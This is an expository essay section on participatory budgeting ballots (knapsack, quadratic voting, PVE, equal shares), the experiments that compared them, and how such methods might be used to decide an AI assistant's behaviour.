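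Groups can also manipulate the vote, even with overlap utility. Suppose the budget is $2 and two voters want to spend it all on one project. Two other voters each want to spend $1 on each of two smaller projects, and their lists have no projects in common. If everyone votes honestly, the second pair get nothing. If the second pair agree to both vote for the same two projects, one from each list, they can tie with the first pair and may win the tie-break.

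The dollar-by-dollar count also has a justification that doesn't involve strategy. Suppose there is a correct budget, each voter perceives it imperfectly, and a ballot's probability falls exponentially as its overlap with that budget shrinks. The count then returns the budget most likely to be correct. These assumptions fit annotators who supply evidence better than they fit a public that disagrees about values. Goel and colleagues do not claim that knapsack voting produces better outcomes for society.

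### What the ballots can hide

Benadè and colleagues assess ballots by distortion, the worst-case loss of welfare from seeing people's votes instead of their values. They assume that each voter's values for the m projects add up to 1. A city that ignored the voters and funded one project at random would then have a distortion of at most m, so any useful ballot should have a distortion below m.

The table shows how distortion grows with the number of projects, leaving out constant factors. Some counting rules use chance to pick the winning set, and others always pick the same set from the same ballots.

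| Ballot | Best rule that uses chance | Best rule without chance |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | m | Between 2^m/√m and m × 2^m |
| Ranking by value | Between √m and √m × log m | m² |
| Ranking by value for money | Between √m and √m × log m | Unlimited |
| Approval above a fixed threshold | At least √m | At most m² for a threshold of 1/m; unlimited above 1/(m − 1) |
| Approval above a random threshold | Between log m / log log m and (log m)² | Not studied |

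Knapsack ballots are no better in the worst case than ignoring the voters. Suppose ten projects each cost the entire budget, and 100 voters split evenly, ten to each project. The ballots then give no reason to prefer any project. Suppose also that each voter's values for the projects add up to 1. The ten voters who chose the library value nothing else, while each of the other 90 divides their value equally between the library and the project they voted for. The library is then worth 55 in total, and every other project is worth 5.

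The worst case is far worse if the rule for choosing projects uses no randomness. Suppose the budget covers any five of ten projects, and each of the 252 possible sets of five gets the same number of votes. Whichever set the city funds could be worth something only to the 1 in 252 voters who chose it. Half of all voters may have cared only about the same unfunded project, in which case the best set would be worth at least 126 times as much as the funded one.

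A knapsack ballot finds the best set when everyone has the same values, as with A, B and C. But when people disagree, the city also needs to know how strongly they feel. A knapsack ballot doesn't record this because it is ordinal, like a pairwise label, and shows only which set each person likes best.

Threshold approval measures strength of preference directly. A voter imagines dividing 1,000 points among the projects, then approves every project that would get at least, say, 100. Any fixed threshold can fail, since voters may approve nearly everything or nothing at all. If the city draws the threshold at random, it has some chance of picking one that separates good projects from poor ones. *Submodular Participatory Budgeting* (2024) reports an even lower distortion for this kind of ballot when a voter's value for a set of projects is the sum of their values for each project.

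These growth rates are not a reliable guide for a short ballot. The proof for random thresholds guarantees a distortion of at most 2 + 16(log₂ m)², which improves on picking a project at random only when there are more than about 1,900 projects. The true distortion is probably much lower, but this theorem alone gives a city with ten projects no reason to change its ballot.

Benadè and colleagues also ran simulations based on Boston's votes of 2015 and 2016, which had ten projects each. They drew small groups of voters, gave them random values consistent with their real ballots, and worked out how they would vote in each format. With the best counting rules that don't use chance, each format lost only 2% to 3% of the possible welfare. Threshold approval lost the least, partly because the researchers had tuned its threshold on separate data. Knapsack ballots did consistently worse than the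 other formats, though the usual way of counting them did better than the usual way of counting K-approval votes.

So how officials count the ballots may matter more than which ballot they use. The best rules search for the set of projects with the smallest worst-case loss. These rules are hard to explain, and Goel and colleagues consider such methods too opaque for official votes. City officials also told Benadè and colleagues that they were reluctant to leave public spending to chance.

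### From portfolios to weights

A knapsack vote produces a list of winning projects. In a participatory value evaluation (PVE), analysts also try to estimate why people chose the projects they did, so that they can assess even portfolios that nobody chose.

*The economics of participatory value evaluation* (Dekker, Koster and Mouter, 2019) describes a PVE on flood protection along the river Waal. Participants saw the cost of each option and its effects on such things as biodiversity, recreation, travel time and the number of households that would have to move. The researchers made 40 versions of these figures and showed each person one.

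Once people have chosen their portfolios, analysts fit a choice model. Hernandez, Mouter and colleagues, in *A comparison of two models of choice behaviour for Participatory Value Evaluation*, describe a fairly simple one. It gives each portfolio p a score:

V(p) = Σ (δ_j + β × x_j) + α × (unspent money)

The sum covers the projects in the portfolio. Here x_j stands for a project's effects, β for the weights people put on those effects, δ_j for any appeal the project has beyond them, and α for the value of leaving money unspent. The probability that someone chooses portfolio p is

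P(p) = e^V(p) / Σ e^V(q)

where q runs over every portfolio that fits the budget. With only two portfolios, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose the scores for A, B and C are a fifth of their values, and unspent money is worth nothing. Then A scores 2, B and C together score 2.8, B and C score 1.4 each on their own, and doing nothing scores 0. The model predicts that 50% of people choose B and C together and 22% choose A. In a real PVE, analysts work backwards from people's choices to find the weights that make those choices most likely.

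Dekker and colleagues use a more complicated model, which compares each project's value per euro with the value of keeping the money. If someone rejects a project she could still afford, this is taken to mean that she would rather keep the money. *A micro-econometric framework for Participatory Value Evaluation* (Dekker, Koster and Mouter, 2024) sets out a later version, in which rejecting a project she can no longer afford implies only that its value per euro is no higher than that of anything she chose. Even this cautious inference can be wrong for all-or-nothing projects. Someone choosing between A and D would sensibly pick A, which would imply that D offers less value per euro than A, when it offers more.

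In the flood study, the estimated weights were 0.087 for each step up in biodiversity and 0.103 for each step up in recreation. Raising both from "no improvement" to "substantial improvement" made a scheme 1.77 times as attractive. Of the other six effects, four had no statistically significant weight and two had weights with the wrong sign. One of those two was the number of households that had to move, with a weight suggesting that people wanted more of them to move. The researchers left all six out of the final model and judged that dropping the two with the wrong sign made little difference to the policy results.

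Finally, analysts rank the affordable portfolios by the sum of all households' expected utilities, giving every household the same weight. The highest-ranked portfolio cost €696 million of the €700 million budget and included the more expensive, nature-friendly scheme at all four places on the river. The third-ranked portfolio cost €641 million, because saving some money was better than spending it on less popular projects. A road project at Kerensheide never made the top ten, even when the researchers cut its assumed cost to €150 million.

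This last calculation gives a PVE an advantage over a knapsack ballot. If a cost estimate changes after people have responded, a PVE can produce a new ranking without a new survey, whereas a knapsack ballot doesn't show how people would have voted at the new cost.

But the ranking also depends heavily on the model. Hernandez and colleagues fitted the simple model and an early version of Dekker and colleagues' model to the same 1,043 responses from a transport survey in Amsterdam. The two models gave mostly the same results for which effects people liked and disliked, but their rankings of the 4,057 affordable portfolios had a correlation of about zero. One model's top portfolio cost the full €100 million and the other's cost €78 million. Much of the difference between the top portfolios came from the value each model gave to unspent money. Without that value, the top portfolios differed by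 only one project, but the full rankings were still almost unrelated. These results are preliminary, but they are a good reason not to rely on a welfare ranking from one model.

Each respondent also makes only one portfolio choice. Boxebeld, Mouter and van Exel (2023), in *Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE)*, consider this less efficient than other ways of eliciting preferences over several attributes. Projects can interact, too. A new cycle bridge may be worth more if the city also builds the path to it. Bahamonde-Birke and Mouter (2019), in *About positive and negative synergies of social projects*, found that ignoring such interactions made the model fit much worse and biased its estimates.

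### Fixed and adjustable budgets

Giving people an adjustable budget, as one version of the flood survey did, adds a second opportunity cost: higher taxes leave them less to spend on themselves. If t is the extra tax per household and there are Q households, then

B + t × Q = unspent money + cost of the chosen projects

A vote with a fixed budget can show that people prefer a bridge to a tunnel, but it gives little evidence of whether they would rather have neither and pay less tax. A vote with an adjustable budget can reveal both preferences, at least in principle.

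In practice, the answers can be hard to believe. An extra euro of tax from each of eight million Dutch households raises €8 million for the government. The flood study's model applied this arithmetic literally and implied that people would give up nearly all their private spending, which the researchers didn't recommend.

In the Amsterdam survey, only 381 of the 1,184 people with an adjustable budget changed it, and 346 of those spent every euro. Many of them seem to have adjusted the tax just enough to pay for the projects they already wanted. If so, we can learn more from their choices about which projects they wanted than about how much tax they would accept.

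### Paying more for each extra vote

Quadratic voting puts the constraint on the votes instead of the projects. Each person gets a stock of credits, and n votes on one option cost n² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100.

The rising price is meant to make people reveal how strongly they feel. Suppose each vote gives a person an expected benefit worth b dollars, and n votes cost n² dollars. Her net gain is b × n − n², which is highest at n = b/2, so if she cares twice as much, she buys twice as many votes. If n votes cost only n dollars, she would buy as many as she could whenever b was above 1, and none when it was below.

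The same reasoning applies across issues when each person has a fixed number of credits. A person with 100 credits could cast 8 votes for privacy, which use 64 credits, and 6 for fewer refusals, which use the other 36. That would be her best choice if she cared a third more about privacy than about fewer refusals and thought each vote was equally likely to affect the outcome on either issue.

Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, explain that quadratic voting originally used real money. Earlier work had shown that only a quadratic price maximizes total welfare, if people agree on the chance that one more vote will change the result. Replacing money with credits stops rich voters from buying more influence, but it also removes some of the information about intensity. Someone who cares deeply about everything gets the same 100 credits as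 someone who hardly cares, so the votes show only which issues matter more to each of them.

Georgescu and colleagues consider collusion the most serious weakness. Suppose one person puts 10 votes on privacy and another puts 10 on fewer refusals, using 100 credits each. If they agree to cast 7 votes each on both issues, each person uses 98 credits and each issue gets 14 votes instead of 10.

Quadratic voting doesn't solve the problem with A, B and C either. People would cast votes in the ratio 10 to 7 to 7, so A would come first and take the whole budget. The developer would have to divide each project's total by its cost to find that B and C are the better use of the money. A developer choosing among expensive improvements needs to know how much people want each one, which quadratic voting measures, and what funding it would displace, which a budget shows.

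### What is scarce in an AI system?

These theories are about public spending and elections, so applying them to AI behaviour takes some guesswork. A developer choosing how an assistant should behave first has to decide what the budget consists of, whereas a city government already knows roughly what its budget is.

Engineering effort is the easiest thing to budget. Staff time and computing cost money, so a company can put a price on each project, as in the $10 million ballot for health conversations. Some prices would depend on which other projects are chosen. For example, clinicians who check the assistant's answers might also produce examples for retraining it, making the two projects cheaper together. The larger drawback is that a ballot on what the company builds doesn't settle whether the assistant should discuss the drowsy friend's medicines.

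A cap on needless refusals gets closer to that question, but the refusal rates of individual rules can no longer simply be added. In the imaginary PVE on health questions, the rule against discussing a named person's health blocked 3% of harmless requests and the rule sending questions about doses to a pharmacist blocked 4%, so a 5% cap kept people from choosing both. But a question about a named friend's dose falls under both rules. If such questions make up 2% of harmless requests, the two rules together block only 5%, and the survey has excluded a combination that meets the cap. The developer would have to estimate the effect of each combination of rules, and ten rules have 1,024 combinations.

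Another problem is that the trade-off between error rates depends on the model. With a given model, a stricter filter might prevent more dangerous answers but cause more needless refusals. A better model could make fewer errors of both kinds. Prices in a city's budget vote usually hold for about a year, but the number of needless refusals it takes to prevent one dangerous answer could change with the next release, and the winning portfolio would then be out of date. Weights from a PVE should last longer. If people would accept 50 needless refusals to prevent one dangerous answer, that ratio is still useful when the model improves, provided they haven't changed their minds.

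The size of the cap is also a value judgement, since nothing in the technology makes 5% the right limit. A developer could let participants adjust it, as in a PVE with an adjustable budget, but then raising it must have a downside for them. In a city, that downside is higher taxes. A company could use a higher subscription price, but this wouldn't affect people who use the free version.

Someone also has to set the costs. For the Amsterdam survey, the researchers and the city's transport authority worked out the ranges of effects together, and the authority was already considering all sixteen projects. An AI developer would have even more control, since outsiders usually can't check its estimates of refusals or dangerous answers.

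Small errors in the cost estimates can change the result. If the developer says that B costs 4 instead of 3, B and C no longer fit within the budget of 6, so everyone votes for A even though nobody's values have changed. A developer that wanted to build A would therefore have a reason to overestimate B's cost. It would help to publish the estimates and have outsiders review them. It would also help to show different people different plausible costs, as PVE researchers do, and check whether the recommended portfolio changes.

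Rights and prohibitions are harder to fit in. Suppose someone believes that an assistant must not pass a user's medical details to an employer, whatever the benefits. She can leave any rule that allows this out of her portfolio. But the welfare calculation treats her refusal as a strong dislike and adds it to everyone else's scores, so enough mild support from other people will outweigh it. Under quadratic voting, she could spend all 100 credits on 10 votes against the rule, but 11 supporters spending one credit each could outvote her.

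The flood study avoided this problem for safety by offering two schemes at each place on the river that gave the same flood protection, so people chose only how to meet the safety standard. A developer could do the same by leaving any option that violates a basic right off the ballot. Voters then couldn't trade that right away, but whoever writes the ballot would decide what counts as a right. People who disagree about whether discussing a friend's medicines breaches privacy couldn't say so on the ballot. The developer could put that question to a separate body, such as a citizens' assembly, before the vote.

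## Experiments that give people different ballots

A simple way to test a ballot is to randomly assign different ballots on the same question to people in a large group and compare the results. Researchers can measure how long each ballot takes, how much people remember afterwards and how they feel about the task. Measuring whether one ballot produces better answers is much harder, because nobody knows the right answers.

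### Six ballots for an imaginary city

In an experiment reported in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) gave different ballots to just over 1,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each person voted once, in one of four elections for an imaginary city with $500,000 to spend. Two elections had 10 projects and two had 20. The researchers took the projects from real votes, and one list ranged in cost from bus arrival monitors at $24,000 to a public toilet at $320,000. They also gave each person a random home on the city map, since people may prefer a library near them.

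Each election used six ballot formats, with about 75 people per format:

| Format | What the voter does | Time to vote | Recall afterwards | How easy it felt | How well it seemed to capture preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-approval | Chooses up to K projects | Shortest | Middling | Easiest, with points close behind | Best |
| Knapsack | Chooses any set within the budget | Short | Middling | Harder than K-approval | No clear difference from K-approval |
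| Ranking by value | Puts all projects in order | Short | Among the best | Harder than K-approval | No clear difference from K-approval |
| Points | Divides 100 points among the projects | Long | Worst | Quite easy | Worse than K-approval |
| Threshold approval | Approves every project worth at least a set number of points to her | Long | Middling | Harder than K-approval | Worse than K-approval |
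| Ranking by value for money | Puts all projects in order of benefit per dollar | Longest | Among the best | Hardest | Worst |

The recall test had three multiple-choice questions. People had to identify the task they had just done, spot a project that wasn't on the list (better parking at the airport), and pick a project they had chosen or put at the top. On average, only 58 of the 75 people in each group passed, even though a pass earned them a 75% bonus.

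People who divided 100 points failed the test most often. Fairstein and colleagues take this and the long voting times as evidence that asking voters for exact values generally isn't feasible. That may be a little strong, because points voters said their task was quite easy, and someone who gave several projects the same high score could reasonably forget which one came top. The test also measures memory of a vote a few minutes old, so it doesn't show whether people would vote the same way next month.

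A points ballot contains more information than a K-approval ballot, because we can usually work out which K projects someone would approve from how she divided her 100 points. But people felt that K-approval captured their preferences better. Fairstein and colleagues suggest that the complexity of points put people off, or that people mistook ease for expressiveness. Each person also saw only one format and had nothing to compare it with. Whatever the reason, a developer shouldn't judge how much information a format collects by how well people feel it captured their preferences.

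Compared with most other voters, K-approval voters also said that the map and the type of project influenced them more. The researchers think the simple format may have left people with attention to spare. If so, people given a demanding ballot think less about the projects because they are busy with the arithmetic.

Fairstein and colleagues see no reason in these results for cities to abandon K-approval. But their comparison with knapsack ballots has a serious gap, because they showed prices only to people whose ballot format required them, and K-approval voters didn't see any. A K-approval voter could therefore pick a $250,000 dog park over the $24,000 bus monitors without knowing that it cost ten times as much. Some of K-approval's popularity may come from sparing voters the unpleasant task of weighing prices. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the spending limit from the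 effect of seeing prices.

The knapsack ballot was one of the quicker formats, even with prices and a budget limit. The screen kept track of how much of the budget remained, so people didn't have to do the sums. Working out the benefit per dollar of every project slowed people down much more.

### Why value for money can be quick or slow

Goel and colleagues had reported the opposite about value-for-money comparisons. When they tested ballots alongside real participatory budgeting votes, these comparisons took much less time than K-approval or knapsack ballots, which took about equally long.

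The two studies required very different amounts of work from participants. Goel and colleagues showed voters two projects at a time and asked which was better value. Fairstein and colleagues asked for a full ranking of 10 or 20 projects. A ranking of 10 projects gives the order of 45 pairs, and a ranking of 20 gives the order of 190. Even someone who sorts as efficiently as possible may need 22 comparisons to rank 10 projects and 62 to rank 20.

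Familiarity could also have played a part. Most of Goel and colleagues' elections had an official K-approval ballot on the same projects, so voters may already have known the list. The Mechanical Turk workers had to learn about an imaginary city.

Like Goel and colleagues' comparisons, pairwise labels for AI are quick to give because each one requires very little from the person. The developer makes up for this by collecting a great many. To compare the effort fairly, we would need to know the total time people spend on each format to reach an equally good decision, rather than the time per screen.

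### Counting by equal shares

Fairstein and colleagues also counted every set of ballots both the usual way, in order of votes, and by the method of equal shares, which gives each voter control of an equal part of the budget.

Suppose a city has $100 and ten voters. Six want a playground and a skate park, which cost $50 each. The other four want a $40 computer corner in the library. Under the usual count, the playground and the skate park get six votes each and use up the budget, so the four library supporters get nothing.

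Under equal shares, each voter controls $10. Among the projects whose supporters can pay the full cost from their own shares, the method funds the one with the lowest cost per supporter. The playground costs its supporters $8.33 each, so suppose it is funded first. Its six supporters have only $10 left between them and can't afford the skate park. The four library supporters still have their $40, which pays for the computer corner.

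That leaves $10 unspent. Fairstein and colleagues handled leftover money by treating every voter as if she slightly liked every project, so the count could continue. When ballots show how much each voter likes a project, the count uses cost per unit of value instead of cost per supporter, and voters who like the project more pay more of its cost.

To test how stable each count was, the researchers drew 40 voters at random from each group, counted their ballots and repeated this 200 times. Under equal shares, most projects won either every time or never, whichever ballot format people had used. Under the usual count, the winners often changed with the format and the sample. The equal-shares winners also rarely changed in smaller samples, even when the count included only 25–50% of the voters. The usual count was nearly as stable only with knapsack ballots, and only in two of the four elections.

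One likely reason is that, under the usual count, a few votes for an expensive project can change much of the result. If the $320,000 toilet gains a few votes and moves to the top, it uses up most of the budget and several smaller projects lose their funding. Under equal shares, a project can only use its supporters' money, so the projects other people chose are less likely to lose funding.

The other likely reason equal shares gives stable results is that project prices, which stay the same whichever ballot people use and whoever turns up, can hold the result steady. A count that ignored the votes and always bought the cheapest projects would be perfectly stable. Fairstein and colleagues noticed that expensive projects rarely won under equal shares. On a simple approval ballot, the $24,000 bus monitors beat the $250,000 dog park on cost per supporter unless the dog park has more than ten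 times as many supporters. The researchers suspect that expensive projects rarely win because the count treats every project a voter approves as equally valuable to her, whatever its size. They didn't test whether the pattern would persist if larger projects counted for more.

Total value doesn't show which count is better. Neither did better on every measure of voters' welfare, and the researchers warn that their measures are very rough. Random samples are also an easier test than real elections, where people who don't vote may want different things from those who do.

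A developer could use equal shares to choose which improvements to fund, much as a city would. The method would suit a product with small groups of users who have particular needs, such as blind people who rely on image descriptions. It is less obvious how to apply it to ordinary annotation, because a pairwise label has no price.

### Credits instead of ratings

Surveys that use rating scales to set priorities let people say that everything is very important. To address this, the Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) adapted quadratic voting to online surveys, so that respondents spend a limited number of credits across related options.

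Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *I can show what I really like*, tested whether quadratic voting gives more accurate answers than a Likert scale, a rating scale with a few ordered steps. They ran two randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk, one about public priorities and the other about the design of a piece of technology. In the first, they compared people's survey answers with how they donated money. When people had enough credits, their quadratic votes matched their behaviour more closely than the ratings did.

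This is better evidence than people's opinions of a ballot, because a donation costs money. The test may favour quadratic voting somewhat, though. Spreading money over several causes is much like spreading credits over them, so some people may have done the same thing twice. This matters little if a developer wants to know how to divide limited resources, but more if the developer wants to know whether an answer is acceptable at all. A person who thinks all four answers to a prompt are dangerous can give each one the lowest rating, while her credits mainly show which answer she thinks is worse than the others.

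Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, had already compared the two methods by randomly assigning people to one or the other. They found some initial evidence that quadratic voting shows more clearly what the most strongly motivated people want, and these people's views matter most in the theoretical argument about distortion.

None of these studies compared credits with pairwise labels, so they don't show that quadratic voting would improve on the way developers usually collect preferences.

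### Votes on how an AI system should behave

The experiments described so far concerned public spending and other subjects outside AI. In *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026) asked people to vote on an AI system's behaviour using InclusiveAI, a platform where people discuss an issue with a chatbot and with each other before voting. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that makes decisions through votes recorded on a blockchain. OpenAI funded the work with a grant, according to Penn State's *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*.

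The 177 participants considered what an image generator should do with the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO", for which it might draw a female nurse and a male CEO. They then divided tokens among four options:

- leave the model as it is
- use more information about the user
- track the user's preferences and apply them
- add specific tags to the request

The researchers randomly varied the voting rule and the distribution of tokens. Some participants voted under quadratic rules, and others used what the paper calls ranked voting, although they also divided tokens among the options. In some groups everyone had the same number of tokens, and in others 20% of the people held 80% of them.

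The first round had 102 people from countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria. Quadratic voters gave about 15% of their tokens to using more information about the user, compared with 27% among ranked voters. In a simple analysis, chance alone would produce an overall difference this large about 2% of the time. In an analysis that allowed the effect of the ballot to depend on how the tokens were shared out, the figure was 11%, which is weak evidence of an effect. The second round had 75 blind people in the United States, and there was no clear effect of the voting method.

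The most popular option also varied little between conditions. In the first round, tracking users' preferences received the largest average share of tokens under all four conditions. In the second, adding tags came first under three of the four. *Inclusive.AI*, an earlier report of the same experiment by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, says that different voting arrangements did produce different winners. This can happen even if the ballot changes no one's mind, because in a group of 25 people the unequal arrangement gives five of them 80% of the tokens, and the result depends heavily on who those five are.

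*Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024) reports a separate experiment on the same platform, in which 114 participants in the United States saw how GPT-4 had interpreted a six-minute clip of a 2020 presidential debate. Participants voted on whether the model should stay as it was, give more specific facts, collect user feedback or analyse the speakers' emotions. The option to give more specific facts came first under all four arrangements, with 33% to 43% of the tokens.

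In theory, the quadratic rule discourages people from putting all their tokens on one option. It probably made so little difference because people in the ranked groups seem to have spread their tokens anyway. Their allocations varied much less from person to person than they would have if everyone had backed a single favourite. They were probably using the tokens to describe their views, with little thought for strategy.

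The researchers were at least as interested in how democratic the process felt. In the image experiment, quadratic voters rated their voting method about 0.4 points fairer on a five-point scale, but gave lower ratings on some other questions, including those on participatory democracy and civil liberties. People with equal tokens were about one point less worried about unexpected results. Participants rated quadratic voting with equal tokens especially highly as a meaningful way to include people's voices.

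We should be cautious about any single result here because the survey covered more than 20 aspects of the process. In each comparison, we would expect about one of them to appear statistically significant by chance. The debate experiment's results for overall satisfaction were also less clear. Quadratic voting with equal tokens scored 3.89 out of 5, the lowest of the four arrangements, and quadratic voting with unequal tokens scored 4.17, the highest. It is easy to understand why equal shares of tokens mattered to people, and I would trust that finding more than the ones about particular kinds of democracy.

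Both experiments gave everyone a limited number of tokens, so they compare two ways of spending a budget and can't show whether having a budget improves people's answers about AI. Before anyone saw a ballot, Sharma and colleagues also had people talk to a chatbot and to each other, which might have brought their views closer together.

### Predicting other choices from an ideal budget

A budget ballot records what someone would like best, which they seldom get. A developer or a city has to combine many people's ideals into a compromise, so it needs to know which compromises each person would accept. Most theories rely on an assumption about this. For example, the proof about honest knapsack ballots assumes that voters care only about how many dollars in the final budget match their own ballot.

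In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025) tested such assumptions in dozens of small polls of Israeli voters. They first asked each person to divide a national or city budget among a few items, usually three. They then showed each person pairs of other budgets and asked which budget in each pair they preferred.

Suppose her ideal is to give 50% to the first item, 30% to the second and 20% to the third. The table shows three budgets that miss this ideal and three reasonable ways to judge them:

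| Budget | Share of the money that matches her ideal | Straight-line distance from her ideal | Worst-funded item, as a share of what she wanted for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41, 30, 29 | 91% | 12.7 | 82% |
| 43, 40, 17 | 90% | 12.6 | 85% |
| 43, 26, 31 | 89% | 13.6 | 86% |

The first budget has the most money matching her ideal budget, the second is the shortest distance from it, and the third funds its worst-funded item best. Her ideal alone doesn't tell us which she would choose.

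The researchers tested these three formulas and two others that compare the proportions of the budgets. Each poll compared two formulas using ten pairs on which they disagreed. Only about 42% of people agreed with one of the two formulas on all ten pairs, and about 52% did on at least nine. Someone guessing at random would agree with one of the formulas on all ten only about 1 time in 500, so people weren't choosing at random. But no formula worked for most people, and matching money was not one of the two best. All five would probably do better on more ordinary choices, because the researchers deliberately chose pairs that divided the formulas.

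People were much more predictable when one budget was plainly closer to their ideal. In one poll, each choice included a budget that was at least as close to the person's ideal on every item and closer on at least one. Of 87 people, 66 chose that budget all ten times and another 13 chose it nine times. So a person's ideal budget shows which direction she wants to move in, but it is a poor guide to what she would give up to get there.

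A follow-up poll shows why. The researchers asked 31 people who had given two items exactly the same amount, such as 30% each, to choose between pairs of budgets that raised one of these items and cut the other. Thirteen of them protected the same item every time, and another 3 did so more than 90% of the time. People should have had no steady favourite if equal amounts meant equal importance. Someone may think that defence and education each deserve 30% and still feel that a cut to education would be far worse than a cut to defence.

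People also treated increases and cuts differently. If only the size of a change mattered, they would answer the same way when the researchers reversed the direction of every change. Only 3 of 61 people did this in all six tests. In another poll of 65 people, even a formula that gave increases and cuts different fixed weights didn't fit anyone's answers throughout.

People may have thought less carefully about their ideal budgets than it appears. The most common answer was 40, 30 and 30 with three items, and an equal split with four or five. An equal split can mean that a person values everything equally, but it is also the easiest answer for someone with no strong view.

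The attention checks raise a similar doubt. Two pairs in each poll included the person's own ideal budget, and Amster and colleagues excluded anyone who turned it down, which removed more than a third of the responses. Many of these people had presumably stopped reading, but some may have entered their "ideal" without much thought and then seen a budget they liked better. The researchers can't tell the two groups apart, and their results describe only the people who passed.

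We therefore shouldn't treat one budget as a full description of someone's values. A participant who gives privacy and accuracy equal shares of a developer's budget may not be willing to trade one for the other evenly. It is better to ask for her budget first and then ask her to compare some likely compromises. Those comparisons are ordinary pairwise questions, so a developer can use both methods.

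### Whether the budget improved the answers

A spending limit seems to add little work when the voting software does the arithmetic. People completed knapsack ballots quickly in both Fairstein and colleagues' experiment and Goel and colleagues' tests. But when people had to calculate value for money across a long list, the extra effort left them feeling less well represented.

Amster and colleagues describe a study of health spending by Skedgel and colleagues (2015), in which some questions were simple choices and others gave people a fixed budget to divide between two programmes. The simple choices were easier, but dividing the budget gave the researchers more detail about people's priorities and trade-offs.

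More detail isn't always more accurate, though. Of these experiments, only Cheng and colleagues' donation test compared people's answers with something they did outside the ballot. It supports using a limited stock of credits rather than a rating scale to learn relative priorities. It provides little evidence about knapsack ballots, where project prices also matter. For money budgets, these experiments provide good evidence that people can manage the task, but not that they give better answers than they would on a K-approval ballot with the prices shown.

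An experiment on AI could test this fairly directly. The developer would tell all participants how much money each change to an assistant would require, or how many needless refusals it would cause. A third of them would choose a set of changes within a limit, a third would approve as many as they liked, and a third would compare changes in pairs. The developer would build or simulate an assistant from each group's answers and let new participants use all three without knowing which was which. Fairstein and colleagues suggest a similar test for cities, in which voters would compare the winning projects from different ballots and say which result they preferred.

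## Experiments on wording, order and reminders of cost

The wording of a ballot can change how people vote even when they have a budget. In the master's thesis *Decision-Making in Participatory Value Evaluation*, de Geus (2019) gave 181 people the same PVE with different descriptions of its projects. They had €7 million to spend on cycling in an imaginary city. Three projects aimed to make cycling safer, and three dealt with delays and a shortage of bicycle parking.

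One group of 63 read an advantage and a drawback of every project. A second group of 59 read only the advantages of the safety projects and only the drawbacks of the others. A third group, also of 59, read the reverse. For compulsory helmets, the advantage was that they save lives and reduce the risk of head injury by up to 65%. The drawback was that cycling has fallen in countries that require them.

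The table shows the share of people who chose each project:

| Project | Read the advantage only | Read both | Read the drawback only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory helmets for some groups | 31% | 27% | 8% |
| Streets where bicycles have priority | 95% | 79% | 93% |
| Junctions redesigned for cyclists | 85% | 73% | 53% |
| Moving lights that help cyclists catch a green light | 68% | 48% | 32% |
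| Short-stay bicycle parking | 32% | 40% | 15% |
| Automated underground garage | 32% | 13% | 12% |

The three versions produced significantly different results for all six projects. Every project except bicycle streets got significantly more support from people who read only the advantage than from people who read only the drawback. Bicycle streets gained support under either one-sided description, and short-stay parking lost support under both.

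These two results may be due to chance, because each group had only about 60 people. The budget could also explain them. All six descriptions changed at once, so someone who decided against helmets after reading about their drawback could spend the money on bicycle streets instead, regardless of what she had read about those streets. If so, a slanted description of one project can change the vote for another.

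The budget also had the same effect as letting people choose any three projects, as in K-approval, because any three cost at most €7 million and any four cost at least €7.2 million. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if one expensive project used up the money for several cheap ones.

A city that counted these votes in the usual way would have funded bicycle streets, junctions and moving lights, whichever group's votes it used. But among people who read the version favourable to safety, the lights beat helmets by only 19 votes to 18. Analysts who estimated weights from the choices, as in a normal PVE, would probably have got different weights from each group.

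The participants weren't typical of the Dutch public. Many had volunteered for research on cycling policy, 77% cycled every day, and 63% had been to university. Framing might have a stronger effect on people who know less about the subject. De Geus suggests that people with strong opinions are harder to influence, but the helmet project was controversial and still lost more than two thirds of its support when people read only its drawback.

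This may not all be framing in the strict sense, because leaving out a drawback also changes what people know. Someone who learns that helmet laws reduce cycling has a good reason to vote against them. However, the one-sided sentences made a difference even though everyone had the same table of figures on the screen, including each project's effects on severe accidents, travel times and bicycle use.

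Many people didn't notice the slant, or at least didn't report it. When de Geus asked whether the descriptions had steered them, 35% and 41% of those who answered in the two one-sided groups said yes, compared with 17% in the neutral group. So a developer can't find out whether a survey is fair just by asking the people who took it.

Asking participants is still useful for finding other problems. In *It should be relevant, reliable and feasible*, de Ruijter, van Exel and Mouter (2026) developed 13 statements that participants can use to judge a choice experiment on qualities such as clarity and completeness, and tested them on 1,020 people. They cite a review of 1,279 choice experiments, only 2% of which tried to understand participants' responses. The statements could help reveal that a survey is confusing, but they might miss a one-sided description, because it can still be clear.

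### Does a budget make people think about what they give up?

People often overlook what else their money could buy, which economists call opportunity cost neglect. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, asked people whether they would buy a DVD for $14.99, and 75% said yes. When the option not to buy also mentioned keeping the money for other purchases, 55% said yes. The reminder added no new information, so people presumably hadn't been thinking about other purchases without it.

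Later studies found much smaller effects. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, combined 39 experiments, with about 14,000 observations in total. The average effect was 0.22 standard deviations, which would reduce the share of people buying something from 50% without a reminder to roughly 40% with one. Without the original study, the effect was 0.16, which would reduce the share to about 43%. Nearly all the choices were hypothetical.

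Maguire and colleagues expected the effect to be stronger in public policy than in consumer purchases, because people aren't spending their own money. The three policy studies had different results. One on healthcare rationing found no effect, and one on choosing healthcare programmes found a moderate effect. The third, in which 181 students in the United States judged how severely to punish crimes, found a fairly large effect. The average was smaller than for consumer purchases, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Three studies are too few to show how much people neglect opportunity costs when they vote on public spending.

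These experiments tested reminders rather than budget ballots. But a knapsack ballot probably works as a reminder, because it lists other uses of the money on the same screen and shows how much is left. In Frederick and colleagues' experiments, stating the price difference between two products moved people towards the cheaper one, even without mentioning other purchases.

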